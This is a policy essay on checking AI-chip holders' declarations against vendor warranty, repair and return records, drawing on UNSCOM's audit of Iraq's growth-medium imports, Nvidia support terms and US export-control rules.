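# Using vendor warranty and return records to check declarations of AI chips

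## Chip declarations, serial numbers and warranty records

Hardware makers keep records of which customer registered a unit for support, who asked for a repair, and which new unit replaced a broken one. A government or an international agency could use these warranty and return records to check what owners of AI chips declare about their holdings. An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor built for training or running AI models, such as the data-center GPUs that Nvidia sells. US export controls restrict who may receive the most advanced accelerators. Some proposed international agreements would also cap the computing power anyone may use to train a model, and enforcing such a cap would require knowing where the chips are.

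Rules like these tend to produce declarations, in which a holder formally states which AI chips it has, how many, and where. The holder may be a company or a state. The verifier, which checks the declaration, might be an international agency, an accredited auditor, or a national regulator such as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that administers export controls. Checking is difficult because the holder writes the declaration and can leave out chips it wants to hide.

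### One accelerator from sale to repair

A serial number identifies a single chip module, board, server or rack and is assigned by its maker, so a finished machine carries several. In a hypothetical example, a chipmaker sells an accelerator module with serial number 1001 to a server builder, which mounts it in a server with seven other modules and gives the server its own serial number. The server builder sells the server to a distributor, the distributor sells it to a reseller, and the reseller sells it to a cloud company, which installs it.

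That is an ordinary route. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe a market in which some buyers go straight to Nvidia, some go to server builders such as Dell or Super Micro, and others buy through a handful of big distributors. Those distributors rarely deal with the final user. They sell to resellers, most of them small firms, scattered around the world. So the direct customer, the firm that buys from the vendor, is often not the end customer, the firm that uses the hardware. ("Vendor" here covers both chipmakers and server builders, since both sell hardware and service it.)

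When a vendor ships a unit, it records the serial number, the customer and the date. For module 1001, the chipmaker's record lists the server builder as the customer and the server builder's record lists the distributor, but neither lists the cloud company.

A warranty is the vendor's promise to repair or replace a unit that fails within a set period, and a customer normally has to identify itself to use it. Suppose the cloud company registers its server for support. The vendor then holds a support entitlement, a recorded right to service tied to a named company and often to a serial number. In the second year, module 1001 begins to produce memory errors. An engineer at the cloud company opens a case, and the vendor agrees that the module is faulty and issues a return merchandise authorization (RMA), which approves the return and records it in the vendor's log. If the vendor ships the new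 module before receiving the faulty one, the transaction is an advance replacement. In either case, the log can now link the faulty module, its replacement (call it 2050), the company that made the request, and an address.

Suppose the cloud company files a declaration the following month. It should list 2050 and no longer list 1001. If it still lists 1001, the verifier has found a mismatch, which is a disagreement between vendor records and the declaration. The most likely explanation is that somebody forgot to update a spreadsheet. A worse mismatch would be an RMA for 1001 filed by a company in another country while the cloud company was still declaring the module as its own. That would suggest diversion, the movement of hardware to a user or country other than the one declared or licensed.

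All of this assumes that the serial number belongs to the chip, but labels are easy to forge. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial-number checks for screening and attestation for stronger confirmation. In attestation, a powered-on chip proves its identity with a built-in cryptographic key.

### Iraq's missing growth medium

Arms inspectors have used suppliers' records to challenge a false declaration before, most famously in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to declare its biological weapons and the means of making them, and the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) had to check the declaration. Iraq admitted only to a small research program in which, it said, ten people at one site had produced ten papers on three bacteria before the work ended in 1990. Inspectors could visit the buildings, but Iraq had cleaned its production sites and removed the documents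 before they arrived, according to *Examples of lessons learned in the course of the work* (2005), a retrospective by UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC.

Iraq could not remove records from the files of its foreign suppliers. It had bought growth medium, the nutrient mix in which laboratories grow bacteria. A weapons plant needs much more of it than hospitals use for diagnosis. In autumn 1994 UNSCOM tried to draw up a material balance, comparing what Iraq had acquired with what it could account for, as FAS's *UNSCOM and the Iraqi Biological Weapons Program* recounts from the UN reports. That December UNSCOM wrote to a handful of governments about sales of biological materials. Israel passed on copies of papers for ten tons of medium that a British company, Oxoid, had sold to Iraq in the 1980s, according to the news agency JTA's summary of a New York Times investigation.

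The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (April 1995) gives UNSCOM's calculation. In 1988 alone, an Iraqi import office brought in nearly 39 metric tons of medium. Iraq maintained that all of it was for hospitals, but by its own figures they used less than 200 kilograms a year. The purchase would have lasted them roughly two centuries, and the manufacturer guaranteed the medium for only four to five years. The packaging did not suit hospital use either. Diagnostic laboratories buy medium in packs of a kilogram or less because it spoils quickly once opened, but Iraq's came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms.

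Inspectors could account for about 22 tons of the medium, which was still in storage, but about 17 tons were missing. Iraq said it had sent the missing medium to provincial hospitals in 1989, and that rioters had destroyed all of it after the war, along with the paperwork. Apparently, none had gone to hospitals in regions without riots. Iraq once produced documents showing that a health ministry store had received the medium, but later admitted that it had "recreated" them. This is a strong argument for checking declarations against records that the declarer did not write.

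On July 1, 1995, Iraq admitted that it had produced biological warfare agents. UNMOVIC attributes the admission to pressure from inspectors who had procurement information about the medium.

I̶t is easy to make too much of this success.

The suppliers' papers helped get Iraq to admit production, but Iraq denied putting any agent into weapons until mid-August, after Hussein Kamel, the general who had run the programs, left for Jordan. The United Nations' October *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) also reports that UNSCOM suspected Iraq of adjusting the figures for agent production and medium consumption in its July draft account to explain the missing tons. A declarer who learns what the verifier knows can rewrite the declaration to fit, which is a reason to have a chip holder sign and finalize its list before it sees any vendor data.

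Suppliers' records have a weakness too, because some of the information in them comes from the customer. Iraq bought a fermenter, a tank for growing bacteria, for its weapons plant at Al Hakam. It named a different site and organization on the end-user certificate, in which the buyer states who will use the goods and where.

Chips should be easier to check than growth medium in one respect, because they have serial numbers and growth medium, a powder, does not. UNMOVIC (2003) later put Iraq's total imports of growth medium at about 43 tons and found that the records balanced overall to within a few percent. This was not good enough, because two types of medium still lacked an adequate account, and for a third, yeast extract, the margin of error was wide enough to hide the 140 kilograms that would make 7,000 liters of anthrax. A few percent of a fleet of 100,000 accelerators would be several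 thousand chips. A verifier with serial numbers need not accept such a margin of error, since it can ask about each chip individually.

### What the published proposals ask for

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements start with the chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking chips and their supply chain to searching for secret data centers. They argue that secret data centers may be hard to detect and that advances in distributed training will let many small sites work as one large one, while the chip supply chain is narrow and easier to watch. They would establish where the chips are at one point in time, either through owners' reports and physical inspection or by monitoring fabrication plants, and then keep the chips under observation. To do this, they discuss using inspectors with security cameras, and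 chips that attest to their own location.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that would set a demanding standard for such a count. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. (The H100 is an Nvidia accelerator, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.) The coalition would find existing chips through methods including supply-chain tracking, mandatory reporting, intelligence work, power monitoring, challenge inspections and whistleblowers.

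Avellar and Grunewald give the most detailed account of a paper trail. A reviewer, who could be an auditor, the exporter's own compliance staff or BIS, would pick a random sample of exported chips and follow each one from manufacturer to exporter to consignee to the final facility. The reviewer would first compare the parties, quantities and destinations in the export license, invoice, purchase order and end-use statement with what BIS authorized. The reviewer would then go through the carrier tracking data, the air waybill or bill of lading that traveled with the goods, and the destination warehouse's receiving reports.

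Avellar and Grunewald rate document checks as having low effectiveness. Companies can forge documents or hide behind obscure corporate structures, and chips are hardest to trace after a resale. Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what a reseller does with the chips unless they had "knowledge" that it meant to divert them, although they must ask questions if they see warning signs. Once a foreign company owns the chips, tracing them further would require access to its records and perhaps inspections abroad, which may be impractical without its government's cooperation. Avellar and Grunewald would therefore use document checks mainly to confirm that US companies and their subsidiaries are not selling directly to prohibited customers. They also propose a central BIS registry of serial numbers and owners, so that the agency could pick chips at random and request their return, but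 recording re-exports in the registry would also depend on other governments.

None of these schemes, as described, uses vendors' service records. None of the ten mechanisms Avellar and Grunewald list is built on warranty claims or RMAs. They cite maintenance, but as evidence that data centers already know how to remove a chip from a server. Scher and Thiergart's two approaches to locating chips are inspection and on-chip attestation, and Scher and colleagues do not include service records among the methods they name. Nobody seems to have published a proposal devoted to warranty records, so the case for using them has to be inferred from similar practices.

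### First customer and later holder

Service records could add a later date to a unit's shipment record, which shows only where the unit first went. The shipment record stays accurate but becomes less informative over time. Avellar and Grunewald encounter this problem when they consider what an inspector should compare a data center's racks with. BIS already has quantities and end users from license applications and export filings, but these give cumulative shipments rather than the stock on site today. US recordkeeping rules do not generally require inventory logs. Avellar and Grunewald mention an exception for a class of specially authorized data centers, which must keep such logs and report to BIS twice a year.

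Iraq's fermenters show how far an installation record can diverge from where equipment actually is. In 1983 a veterinary laboratory received a fermenter line for making vaccine, and a record of that installation would have placed the line there indefinitely. In November 1988 Iraq moved it to Al Hakam, where it was running by the following February. Iraq later claimed that the line had not worked before the move, citing its attempts to get the supplier to fix the faults. UNMOVIC's *The Biological Weapons Programme* reports that information from the company contradicted this, as did an Iraqi scientist in interviews. The dispute with the supplier had concerned the building, which the company had supplied in the same package, not the fermenters. The company's information is the closest precedent in the Iraqi case for a vendor's after-sales file, and it bore on the condition of equipment years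 after the sale.

For accelerators, it is more useful to know who had the unit. A warranty record can show this because an H100 cost about $31,000 at the 2025 price, and a company whose unit failed would presumably want a replacement. Some records are stronger evidence than others. A support registration shows only that someone entered a serial number and a company name in a form. A return is stronger evidence because the vendor receives the faulty module and reads the serial number on it, so whoever sent it must have had it or dealt with someone who did.

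The later date of warranty records would also help check claims that chips have been scrapped. In 1992 Iraq declared that it had destroyed 89 Scud-type missiles. The true figure was 83, and according to the United Nations, Iraq had inflated the number to conceal that it was building its own missile engines. A chip holder could similarly understate its stock by falsely reporting accelerators as scrapped. A repair request for one of the "scrapped" modules six months later would contradict that claim, which a shipment record cannot do.

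A missing warranty record means much less. A unit that nobody registers and that never fails leaves no record with the vendor after shipment, whether it sits in the declared rack or in another country. A holder who needs service can lie about where the equipment is. The United Nations reported in April 1995 that Iraq had also falsified the information it used to import spare parts for the equipment at Al Hakam.

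## What chipmakers and server builders record

Nvidia's published support terms and manuals describe repairs in enough detail to work out which records a repair creates. Repairs are easiest to follow for a DGX, the server Nvidia sells under its own name, because Nvidia supports the whole machine. When another company built the server, the records are spread across several companies.

### A DGX repair from start to finish

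Support records begin before a machine breaks. Nvidia's *Services for DGX Products Terms and Conditions* (2023) requires anyone who buys a DGX to buy a support plan, which starts on the day Nvidia ships the machine. The customer gets an entitlement certificate by email. According to Nvidia's enterprise support guide, each entitlement has a unique code, the Product Activation Key (PAK ID), and shows when support begins and ends. Nvidia uses the entitlement to find the customer's account, the product and, "when applicable", the serial number. The customer must also register the machine, or Nvidia owes them no service.

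A verifier could start with the company name and the dates. If a company declares that it acquired its first DGX systems in June, but its entitlements began in January, the verifier should ask where the machines were for those five months. There may be an innocent explanation, such as an unfinished data center. An entitlement shows that a company paid for support, but the machine may no longer be in the building.

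Suppose a GPU in the DGX begins to fail, as module 1001 did in the earlier example, and an engineer opens a support case. The case gets a number and goes into the customer's account. Nvidia's *Enterprise Support and Services User Guide* tells customers to have ready the product number, the serial number, the entitlement or PAK ID, the software versions, the error messages, and details of when the fault began and what had changed. They can also attach log files, screen captures and network diagrams. A verifier needs only the serial number, company and date to show that someone speaking for the company treated the unit as its own on a given day. According to Nvidia's *Enterprise Support Services* page, customers without an active entitlement can open a case without logging in, so the evidence is better if the person did log in.

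The diagnostic logs may be more useful to a verifier than the case itself. Nvidia's current instructions, *GPU Debug Guidelines* (2026), ask for operating system and driver details, logs from Nvidia's diagnostic software, and the output of a script called nvidia-bug-report. An older guide, Nvidia's *RMA Process* (March 2023), explains that the script collects system logs and information from nvidia-smi, a command that reports on the GPUs in a machine. The command can print the serial number of every GPU present, as a sample from a three-GPU system shows (Nvidia, 2023). So a ticket about one faulty module probably also identifies the healthy modules beside it. According to its *PowerEdge* support page, Dell also expects customers to send nvidia-smi output when they report a bad GPU, and the full output for its example server would cover ten cards.

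If that is typical, service records cover many more units than the ones that break. When 100 GPUs fail in 100 different eight-GPU servers, the logs could identify all 800 modules rather than just the 100 returned. The vendor would have to keep the logs, though, and a customer can edit a text file before sending it. Even an unedited log can mislead, because the 2023 guide advises customers to try a suspect GPU in a different system to see whether the fault follows the board. The log can then place a module in a server where it was installed only for a test.

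Nvidia starts an RMA only after a support engineer has confirmed the customer's entitlement and established through troubleshooting that the hardware needs replacing. Customers usually have to run the field diagnostic first, Nvidia's most authoritative test of a GPU's health. For memory faults, Nvidia's *RMA Policy* sets numerical thresholds. A GPU remaps a bad row of memory by using a spare row in its place. It raises a failure flag if, for example, uncorrectable errors require a ninth remapping in one memory bank, or if the total number of such remappings reaches 512. The field diagnostic must then validate the flag.

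When a vendor approves a return, it records an RMA number, a date and a technical reason. Someone normally has to run software on the GPU to produce that reason, so an approved RMA with a diagnostic log attached is decent evidence that the module was installed and powered on somewhere shortly before.

Nvidia promises in its DGX terms to ship the replacement within one business day of approval, possibly before the faulty part comes back. A customer that gives a false delivery address does not get its part, or has to find someone to forward it, so the shipping address is more trustworthy than one on a registration form. The record of a repair visit is better still, because it gives a location where someone from outside the customer's company worked on the machine. Nvidia sometimes sends technicians to install parts, and its *Value Add Support Services* include, in some regions, an engineer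 on site within four hours.

Under the DGX terms, Nvidia decides whether to replace a part or the whole product, so one RMA can change one serial number or many. Nvidia may also use refurbished parts. The terms don't specify whether a refurbished module keeps its serial number, so a verifier would need to find out. If it does, Nvidia could repair module 1001 and legitimately send it to another company as a replacement, and its presence in that company's server would look like diversion.

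The customer has to return the faulty part within 10 days of the replacement's arrival. The part has to be handed to the carrier in the packaging Nvidia provided, marked with the RMA number. If the customer misses the deadline, Nvidia treats the replacement as a purchase and bills the customer the current list price, unless it has agreed in writing to extend the deadline or waive the return.

What the declaration should contain depends on how this step ends. If Nvidia receives the faulty module, the new serial number replaces the old one. If Nvidia sends an invoice or grants a waiver instead, the customer may well still have both modules, one of them broken. A verifier should not automatically cross out the old serial number after every replacement, because some holders would then keep a module that is no longer declared. It should ask the vendor for the receipt of the return or, if there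 is none, for the invoice or waiver.

### Resale, relocation and the yearly inventory

A company cannot transfer its support entitlement. Nvidia's DGX terms end the service when the product passes to another party, as do the terms for other builders' servers in its *Enterprise Solution Support* (2025). This helps a verifier if the new owner asks for support, because Nvidia can then see that the company name doesn't match the serial number. But the new owner has little reason to ask without an entitlement. The rule also doesn't stop the original customer from filing a claim on the new owner's behalf.

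Customers must also notify Nvidia when they relocate entitled equipment, because Nvidia needs a correct address to deliver parts by the next business day. After a move, a customer with four-hour replacement for a DGX may get slower service for up to four weeks. If Nvidia does not offer four-hour service at the new site, the customer gets the best level available there. Setting up new on-site services can take up to eight weeks. Companies that pay for fast repairs therefore have a good reason to report a move promptly, but those that can wait a week for a part have much less reason, and those hiding a move have no reason to report it.

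A verifier would use these notices mainly for their dates. A declaration gives the equipment's locations on one day, while a relocation notice shows when the equipment was supposed to move. If a holder told Nvidia in January that it was moving a cluster out of Malaysia but declared the cluster there in March, one of the two statements is wrong or out of date.

Nvidia's support terms contain something close to a chip declaration. Customers who buy Enterprise Solution Support must complete a yearly "True-Up", in which they and an Nvidia account manager audit the inventory of products eligible for support. The customer supplies the information within 15 days of the end of the calendar year. Nvidia can ask for more documents or audit the site, and if it finds the customer underpaid by more than 5 percent, the customer also pays the reasonable cost of the audit.

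The True-Up exists to bill customers for newly acquired products, so it captures purchases better than disposals and gives customers a financial reason to underreport. It is still useful to a verifier because it is an inventory the company gave to someone else for a different purpose. If a company declared 4,000 GPUs to a regulator and reported 6,000 to its supplier in the same January, a verifier could find the discrepancy by comparing the two. The comparison would miss 2,000 GPUs hidden from both, though one might still be discovered if it broke and the company made a warranty claim.

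The contract determines how much location information the inventory contains. Some entitlements cover every eligible product in a customer account, while others cover only products within the physical and logical boundaries of a single data-center cluster. Cluster-level entitlements are more useful to a verifier because they connect a group of products to one place. Customers must also register an installation address "as applicable".

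Coverage also varies by GPU type. One of Nvidia's account-level support packages covers GPUs from the H100 SXM to the GB300 but excludes PCIe GPUs. PCIe GPUs are cards that plug into a standard server slot, while SXM modules sit on a special baseboard, so PCIe GPUs are probably the easiest accelerators to remove and reinstall elsewhere.

### Which serial number?

Every Nvidia GPU has a label with a printed serial number and a barcode. Software can also read a serial number, either through the nvidia-smi tool or through the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small processor that administrators use to manage a server remotely. Nvidia gives instructions for finding GPU serial numbers with the BMC tools of Dell, HPE and Lenovo. Some servers have no BMC, and some BMCs cannot list a GPU's serial number.

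But a server has serial numbers at several levels. Nvidia's instructions include sample output from Redfish, a standard interface for querying a BMC. One query returns an entry for the HGX baseboard, the board that carries the SXM modules, with its own serial number, part number and production date. Another returns an entry for an individual GPU module. In the sample, the serial number field for the chassis is empty, and one of the two entries for the GPU has a part number but no serial number.

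A support contract may refer to a whole server, a shipment record to a baseboard and an RMA to a single module. If a declaration lists modules and the vendor's entitlement record lists servers, the two can describe the same hardware without sharing any identifier. Matching them requires an assembly record, which shows which modules went onto which baseboard and into which server. Whoever assembled the server would normally hold that record, and it becomes slightly less accurate with each later repair. It makes sense for declarations to list modules, because a rule that caps computing power has to count accelerators, and modules can move between servers.

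### Repairs on other companies' servers

If Dell, HPE, Lenovo, Supermicro or Gigabyte built the server, Nvidia's *GPU Expert Support* (2025) terms offer the customer help with diagnosing a GPU but require the RMA for a faulty one to go through the original equipment manufacturer (OEM), here the server builder. Under the current debug guidelines, customers likewise submit a ticket to their system vendor and ask it when and how to run the field diagnostic. The 2023 guide had directed RMA requests to Nvidia's own portal.

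The records of a failure are therefore split between two companies. Nvidia may have the diagnostic case and the registered installation address, while the server builder has the RMA, the replacement's serial number and the delivery address. The server builder presumably then makes its own claim against Nvidia for the bad module, and Nvidia's records of that claim list the server builder as the customer. A verifier that asked only Nvidia could see that a cloud company had complained about a GPU, but not what replaced it.

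Sometimes Nvidia does not deal with the user at all. Under its software support policy, updated in August 2026, partners that build Nvidia software into their own products handle all support for their customers and pass on only the problems they trace to Nvidia. The partner sends logs and its analysis, and must leave out personal data about or from the end customer. Because the restriction covers only personal data, a partner could still name the customer's company, but Nvidia does not ask for the name in the policy.

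Nvidia replaces its own networking hardware directly for customers who buy the right support, even where GPU returns go through a server builder. A verifier might be able to use this exception, because large AI clusters need many switches and cables. If a company declares a few hundred accelerators but Nvidia is replacing switches for a network sized for 20,000, the verifier has a good reason to visit.

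Resellers and system integrators also keep return files, but a return is weak evidence that the part was faulty. *No Trouble Found RMA*, a support page from the US system integrator Exxact, lists at least 25 tickets in which a GPU or other part that a customer had reported as faulty passed full diagnostics. It lists at least 30 more in which the cause was configuration or software. An integrator might well send such a part back to the customer. In that case, the return is still good evidence of who had the part, but the serial number should stay in the declaration.

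A contract manufacturer, which assembles boards or servers for another brand, should have excellent production records but almost no records of the hardware after it ships. Its files could show how many modules it built into servers and where it sent them. They would be most useful for reconstructing the assembly record when the brand's own copy is incomplete.

### How much the chipmaker knows about its end customers

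Nvidia (2026) assigns revenue to countries by the headquarters of its direct customers, and warns investors in its report for the quarter that ended on July 26 that the end customer and shipping location may be different. Customers headquartered in Taiwan accounted for $27.0 billion of $96.2 billion in revenue, or 28 percent. Big contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta are based in Taiwan, so much of the hardware these customers bought presumably went into servers for other companies.

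This accounting convention is weak evidence that Nvidia does not know where its chips go, because its sales department may know more than the accounts show. The same report divides data-center revenue between "hyperscale" customers and everyone else, and Nvidia moved one company between the groups that quarter because that company's business model had changed. The account managers who run the yearly True-Ups must also know their customers fairly well. Nvidia probably knows least about small buyers at the end of a chain of resellers, which is where a diverted chip is likely to be.

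### AMD, Huawei and chips for internal use

AMD offers a way to check that a serial number is real. A customer scans a device's barcode or enters its serial number and receives a hardware bill of materials, a structured record of what the device is and where it came from. Its fields include the manufacturing lot, the wafer, the die's position on the wafer and the factory's location, according to AMD's *Why Device Provenance Matters*. AMD signs each bill of materials cryptographically, and a second service confirms that AMD issued it and that nobody has altered it. AMD also provides a software interface, so a verifier with access could presumably check a long list of serial numbers automatically.

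Checking declared serial numbers against AMD's service would catch a holder who invents numbers to pad a declaration, perhaps to cover for modules it has sold, but not one who copies the number of a real device elsewhere. The fields that AMD describes stop at manufacturing and packaging and don't include the owner or installation site, so the service can complement warranty records but not replace them. AMD says that coverage begins with its silicon components and will extend to subsystems later. Checking a declaration that lists whole accelerator modules may depend on that extension.

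Huawei designs Ascend accelerators and sells servers containing them under the Atlas name, so a single company would hold the shipment, assembly and repair records for those servers. These records should be easier to link than Nvidia's, but a verifier would have no independent server builder's records to compare them with.

Declarations of Google's TPUs, the accelerators it designs largely for its own data centers, are even harder to check with these records. When a TPU fails there, Google is the customer that reports the fault, the vendor that replaces the chip and the company that would file the declaration, so its repair log would not be independent evidence, though it might be very thorough. The nearest outside records would belong to the companies that fabricate and assemble the chips. They could help establish how many TPUs exist, but not which ones are still running.

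### Gaps in the service records

Big cloud companies may be the largest gap in these records. Hyperscale customers accounted for $48.7 billion of Nvidia's $89.0 billion in data-center revenue in the July quarter. A company with that much hardware has good reason to employ its own technicians, keep its own spares and return faulty modules in batches. The vendor's log would then show the right company, but the address might be a central warehouse and the date might be weeks after the module was replaced. The contracts that would show whether returns work this way are private.

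Smaller customers can also keep and install their own spares. DGX owners can buy them from distributors and authorized partners, and they manage the spares themselves. An engineer can install one without opening a support case, and the vendor learns of the swap only if the company later returns the broken part. Until then, the vendor's records still associate the removed module with the server, although a different one is running. Declarations should also include spares, since a working module can be installed in a few minutes.

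Some customers cannot return broken parts because the parts might contain sensitive data. Nvidia sells these customers media retention services for DGX systems and network switches, which let them keep the parts. One version covers only solid-state drives, while a "comprehensive" version covers other eligible components. When a customer keeps a part, the vendor ships a replacement and never reads the serial number on the original. Customers with the most secret work are presumably the most likely to pay for this. A retained GPU might also be repairable, and independent workshops fix accelerators outside the vendor's system.

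Coverage also expires. According to Nvidia's *References and Guidelines*, the company's own switches, adapters and cables have a one-year limited warranty without a support contract. Under that warranty, Nvidia normally waits for the defective unit before shipping a replacement, which is the better order for a verifier. Beyond the limited standard warranty on its hardware, Nvidia supports only customers who have bought a contract. Under Enterprise Solution Support, a customer that lets its contract lapse and later wants to renew it must pay for the missing period as well as the new one, plus any reinstatement fee. Owners of older accelerators will often decide that this is not worth it, so a chip generates fewer records as it ages and becomes more likely to change hands.

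Second-hand units are mostly absent from these records because support ends on transfer. Nvidia's consumer warranty is even narrower. It covers only the original purchaser and is void if the customer uses the product in a data center or a commercial GPU cluster, so anyone running a cluster of gaming cards would have to lie to make a claim. The DGX terms exclude damage from unauthorized repairs, and a customer who removes the original hardware case to service the machine loses support for it.

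The main records compare as follows. Vendors do not publish their records of assembly and service visits, so some of the entries on these are inferences from how the business works.

| Record | Usual holder | Main fields | What it can confirm | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipment record | Chipmaker or server builder | Serial number, direct customer, date | That the unit exists and who first bought it | Later owners, and end customers who bought through a reseller |
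| Assembly record | Server builder or contract manufacturer | Serial numbers of modules, baseboard and server | Which modules left the factory together | Every later swap |
| Support entitlement and registration | Nvidia, for DGX and its support packages; otherwise the server builder | Company, PAK ID, start and end dates, installation address, sometimes a serial number | That a company claimed the product during a given period | Units without support, resold units, false addresses |
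| Yearly True-Up inventory | Nvidia | Products eligible for support, new purchases | What the company told its supplier it had | Products hidden from the supplier, and probably many disposals |
| Support case with logs | Whoever diagnosed the fault | Company, date, fault, software versions, probably the serial numbers of all GPUs in the server | Which modules were running together | The server's physical location, and servers that never need help |
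| RMA and replacement | Nvidia for DGX; otherwise the server builder | Old and new serial numbers, delivery address, date of return, invoice or waiver | That one module replaced another, and whether the old one came back | In-house repairs, swaps from spares, the fate of retained parts |
| On-site service visit | Vendor or its agent | Site, date, part replaced | That the machine was at that address on that day | Sites where customers install their own parts |
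| Provenance record | AMD | Lot, wafer, die position, factory | That a serial number belongs to a genuine device | Owner, location and copied serial numbers |

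## Who can require the records, and across which borders

By default, the companies that hold these records don't have to share them with a verifier. A vendor could volunteer them, or its customers could agree to disclosure in a contract. A licensing agency could require them as a condition of an export license. A legislature could order vendors to report, as the US Congress did with carmakers, or states could agree in a treaty to collect the records and pass them on.

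### Volunteers and contracts

A voluntary agreement binds only the vendor that signs it. After A. Q. Khan's nuclear smuggling network was exposed in 2004, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began asking companies, with their governments' consent, to voluntarily report suspicious enquiries about nuclear-related equipment. Repair files are harder to share than enquiries from strangers, because a vendor usually owes its support customers confidentiality unless the law compels disclosure. A vendor that voluntarily opened its files to an inspector could therefore be in breach of contract.

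The vendor can avoid this by getting the customer's consent. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) advises sellers to collect delivery and installation addresses, the name of the next buyer if the customer plans to resell, and a signed promise to follow US export rules and pass them on to later buyers. A vendor that follows this advice could add a sentence to the signed promise allowing it to confirm serial numbers, repairs and replacements to a named verifier.

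Whom that sentence binds depends on where it appears. In a sales contract, it binds only the direct customer unless every reseller down the chain repeats it, and someone who buys a used server from a liquidator has signed nothing. In the support terms or on the RMA form, it binds whoever asks for the repair, so it reaches the later holder the verifier wants to know about. But a holder with something to hide can read the form and decide not to make a claim.

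### Do US inspection powers reach an RMA log?

US export rules probably let officials require return merchandise authorization (RMA) logs for exported hardware, although the main rules never mention them. The broadest power is in section 758.7 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), *Authorities of the Bureau of Industry and Security, Office of Export Enforcement*. It lets enforcement officials require anyone subject to US export laws, including consignees and end users, to produce "any books, records and other information". The examples include invoices, inspection reports and technical documentation, and a repair log would fit easily among them.

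Companies can only produce the records they have kept. BIS's *Part 762*, as it stood in August 2026 before BIS amended it again in November, requires them to keep correspondence, contracts, financial records and other records about exports and any known later transfers. A chipmaker that ships a replacement module from Texas to Malaysia is exporting it, so the rule covers the emails and log entries behind that shipment.

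Part 762 exempts 36 kinds of paper from the duty to keep records, and the fifth is the "warranty certificate". This exemption probably doesn't cover RMA logs, because a warranty certificate promises coverage rather than recording a claim. Companies must still keep warranty certificates for certain firearms if they issued the certificates for an address outside the United States, and they must keep the serial numbers of the firearms they export. BIS could add AI accelerators to both provisions with a very short amendment.

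The biggest gap is domestic. BIS's powers exist to enforce export law, and when a US cloud company replaces a module in its own Texas data center, nothing has left the country. Those powers would therefore be of little use for checking American declarations under an international cap on computing power. Checking them would need a new statute.

Older records may be gone too, because companies only have to keep them for five years from the export, any known re-export or the end of the transaction, whichever is latest. A vendor could have deleted its file on a module that it shipped in early 2021 and never heard about again. Once BIS requests a record, the company may not destroy it, even if it is more than five years old, so a verifier that expects to need old files should have BIS ask for them early.

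Searching the records could also be slow. Part 762 requires a company that stores its documents as digital images to be able to find them by party, country or document number, but not by serial number. Vendors can presumably search their RMA databases by serial number, because their support staff need to, but they may not be able to search the related shipping papers that way.

Vendors also have to pay attention to their own service records. Under BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance, a request to repair an item with a doubtful license history is a red flag, and the vendor must resolve it before going ahead. A customer's refusal of routine maintenance is another red flag. Vendors may not "self-blind" by cutting off information that would normally reach them. So if an RMA request for a restricted accelerator comes from a country to which nobody was licensed to export it, the vendor must resolve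 that red flag before shipping the part.

A vendor can, however, refuse the repair without telling BIS. The guidance tells a company that still has concerns to refrain from the transaction or to submit the information to BIS, for example in a license application. If the vendor refrains, the system's best evidence of diversion could stay in a closed support ticket and never reach BIS.

Vendors still openly do some repairs for restricted customers. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (May 2026) clarified that a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China needs a license for advanced accelerators even if it operates elsewhere. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that the guidance did not require anyone to stop servicing servers already in place, so vendors can keep collecting records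 about them.

### Replacement parts without a new license

Section 740.10 of the EAR contains an exception for servicing and replacement parts, because a vendor that had to apply for a license for every broken part would lose customers. The chip controls of October 2022 left the exception available for advanced accelerators in many destinations. Its conditions are useful to a verifier. The exporter may replace parts only one for one, and only in equipment that reached the customer legally. The old part must then be destroyed abroad or returned promptly to the supplier.

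This is stricter than Nvidia's DGX terms. If the new module was shipped under the exception, the customer is not allowed to pay to keep the old one. A customer that retains parts for secrecy has to destroy them. If a verifier finds both serial numbers in the same building, either the old module's return is late or there has been a violation.

For a limited list of items, the exception also requires the exporter to record the type of repair, the equipment's location, who received it, and a certification that the old part was destroyed or returned. A verifier would design nearly the same record for accelerators.

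### License conditions and the November rule

BIS can ask for much more when a company needs its permission. Its Data Center Validated End User program, created in 2024, lets approved foreign data centers receive advanced chips without a separate license for each shipment. The inventory logs that Avellar and Grunewald mention come from this program. The holder produces these logs itself, so a verifier would still need the vendor's records to check them. BIS could require both in the same authorization.

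Requiring an annual copy of the repair log seems modest compared with the license conditions on chip sales to China. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some accelerators for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the conditions include testing in the United States by a lab free of Chinese control and a limit on shipments to half the volume that goes to US customers. BIS also looks at the buyer's physical security and screening of remote users.

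A license condition applies only to people who need a license, and until recently few buyers in Southeast Asia did. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes a Los Angeles prosecution over shipments labeled for Malaysia or Singapore. The shipping paperwork seemed valid because neither destination required a license at the time.

Since November 19, 2026, BIS's interim final rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required exporters to get a license to send advanced accelerators to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to have a higher than normal risk of diversion. This requirement does not apply when the chips are for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, provided the exporter reports the transaction. BIS has posted instructions for these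 reports and warns that they may change. It would help verifiers if the final version required serial numbers, because a report of quantities alone can't be matched to a repair.

As of March 2026, BIS's *Part 743* requires exporters of some high-performance computers to report serial numbers and the end user's name and address by the end of the month after shipment. Exporters of large shipments of thermal imaging cameras have a similar duty. Neither report covers what happens after delivery, but requiring exporters to report later replacements would be a small change to the existing forms.

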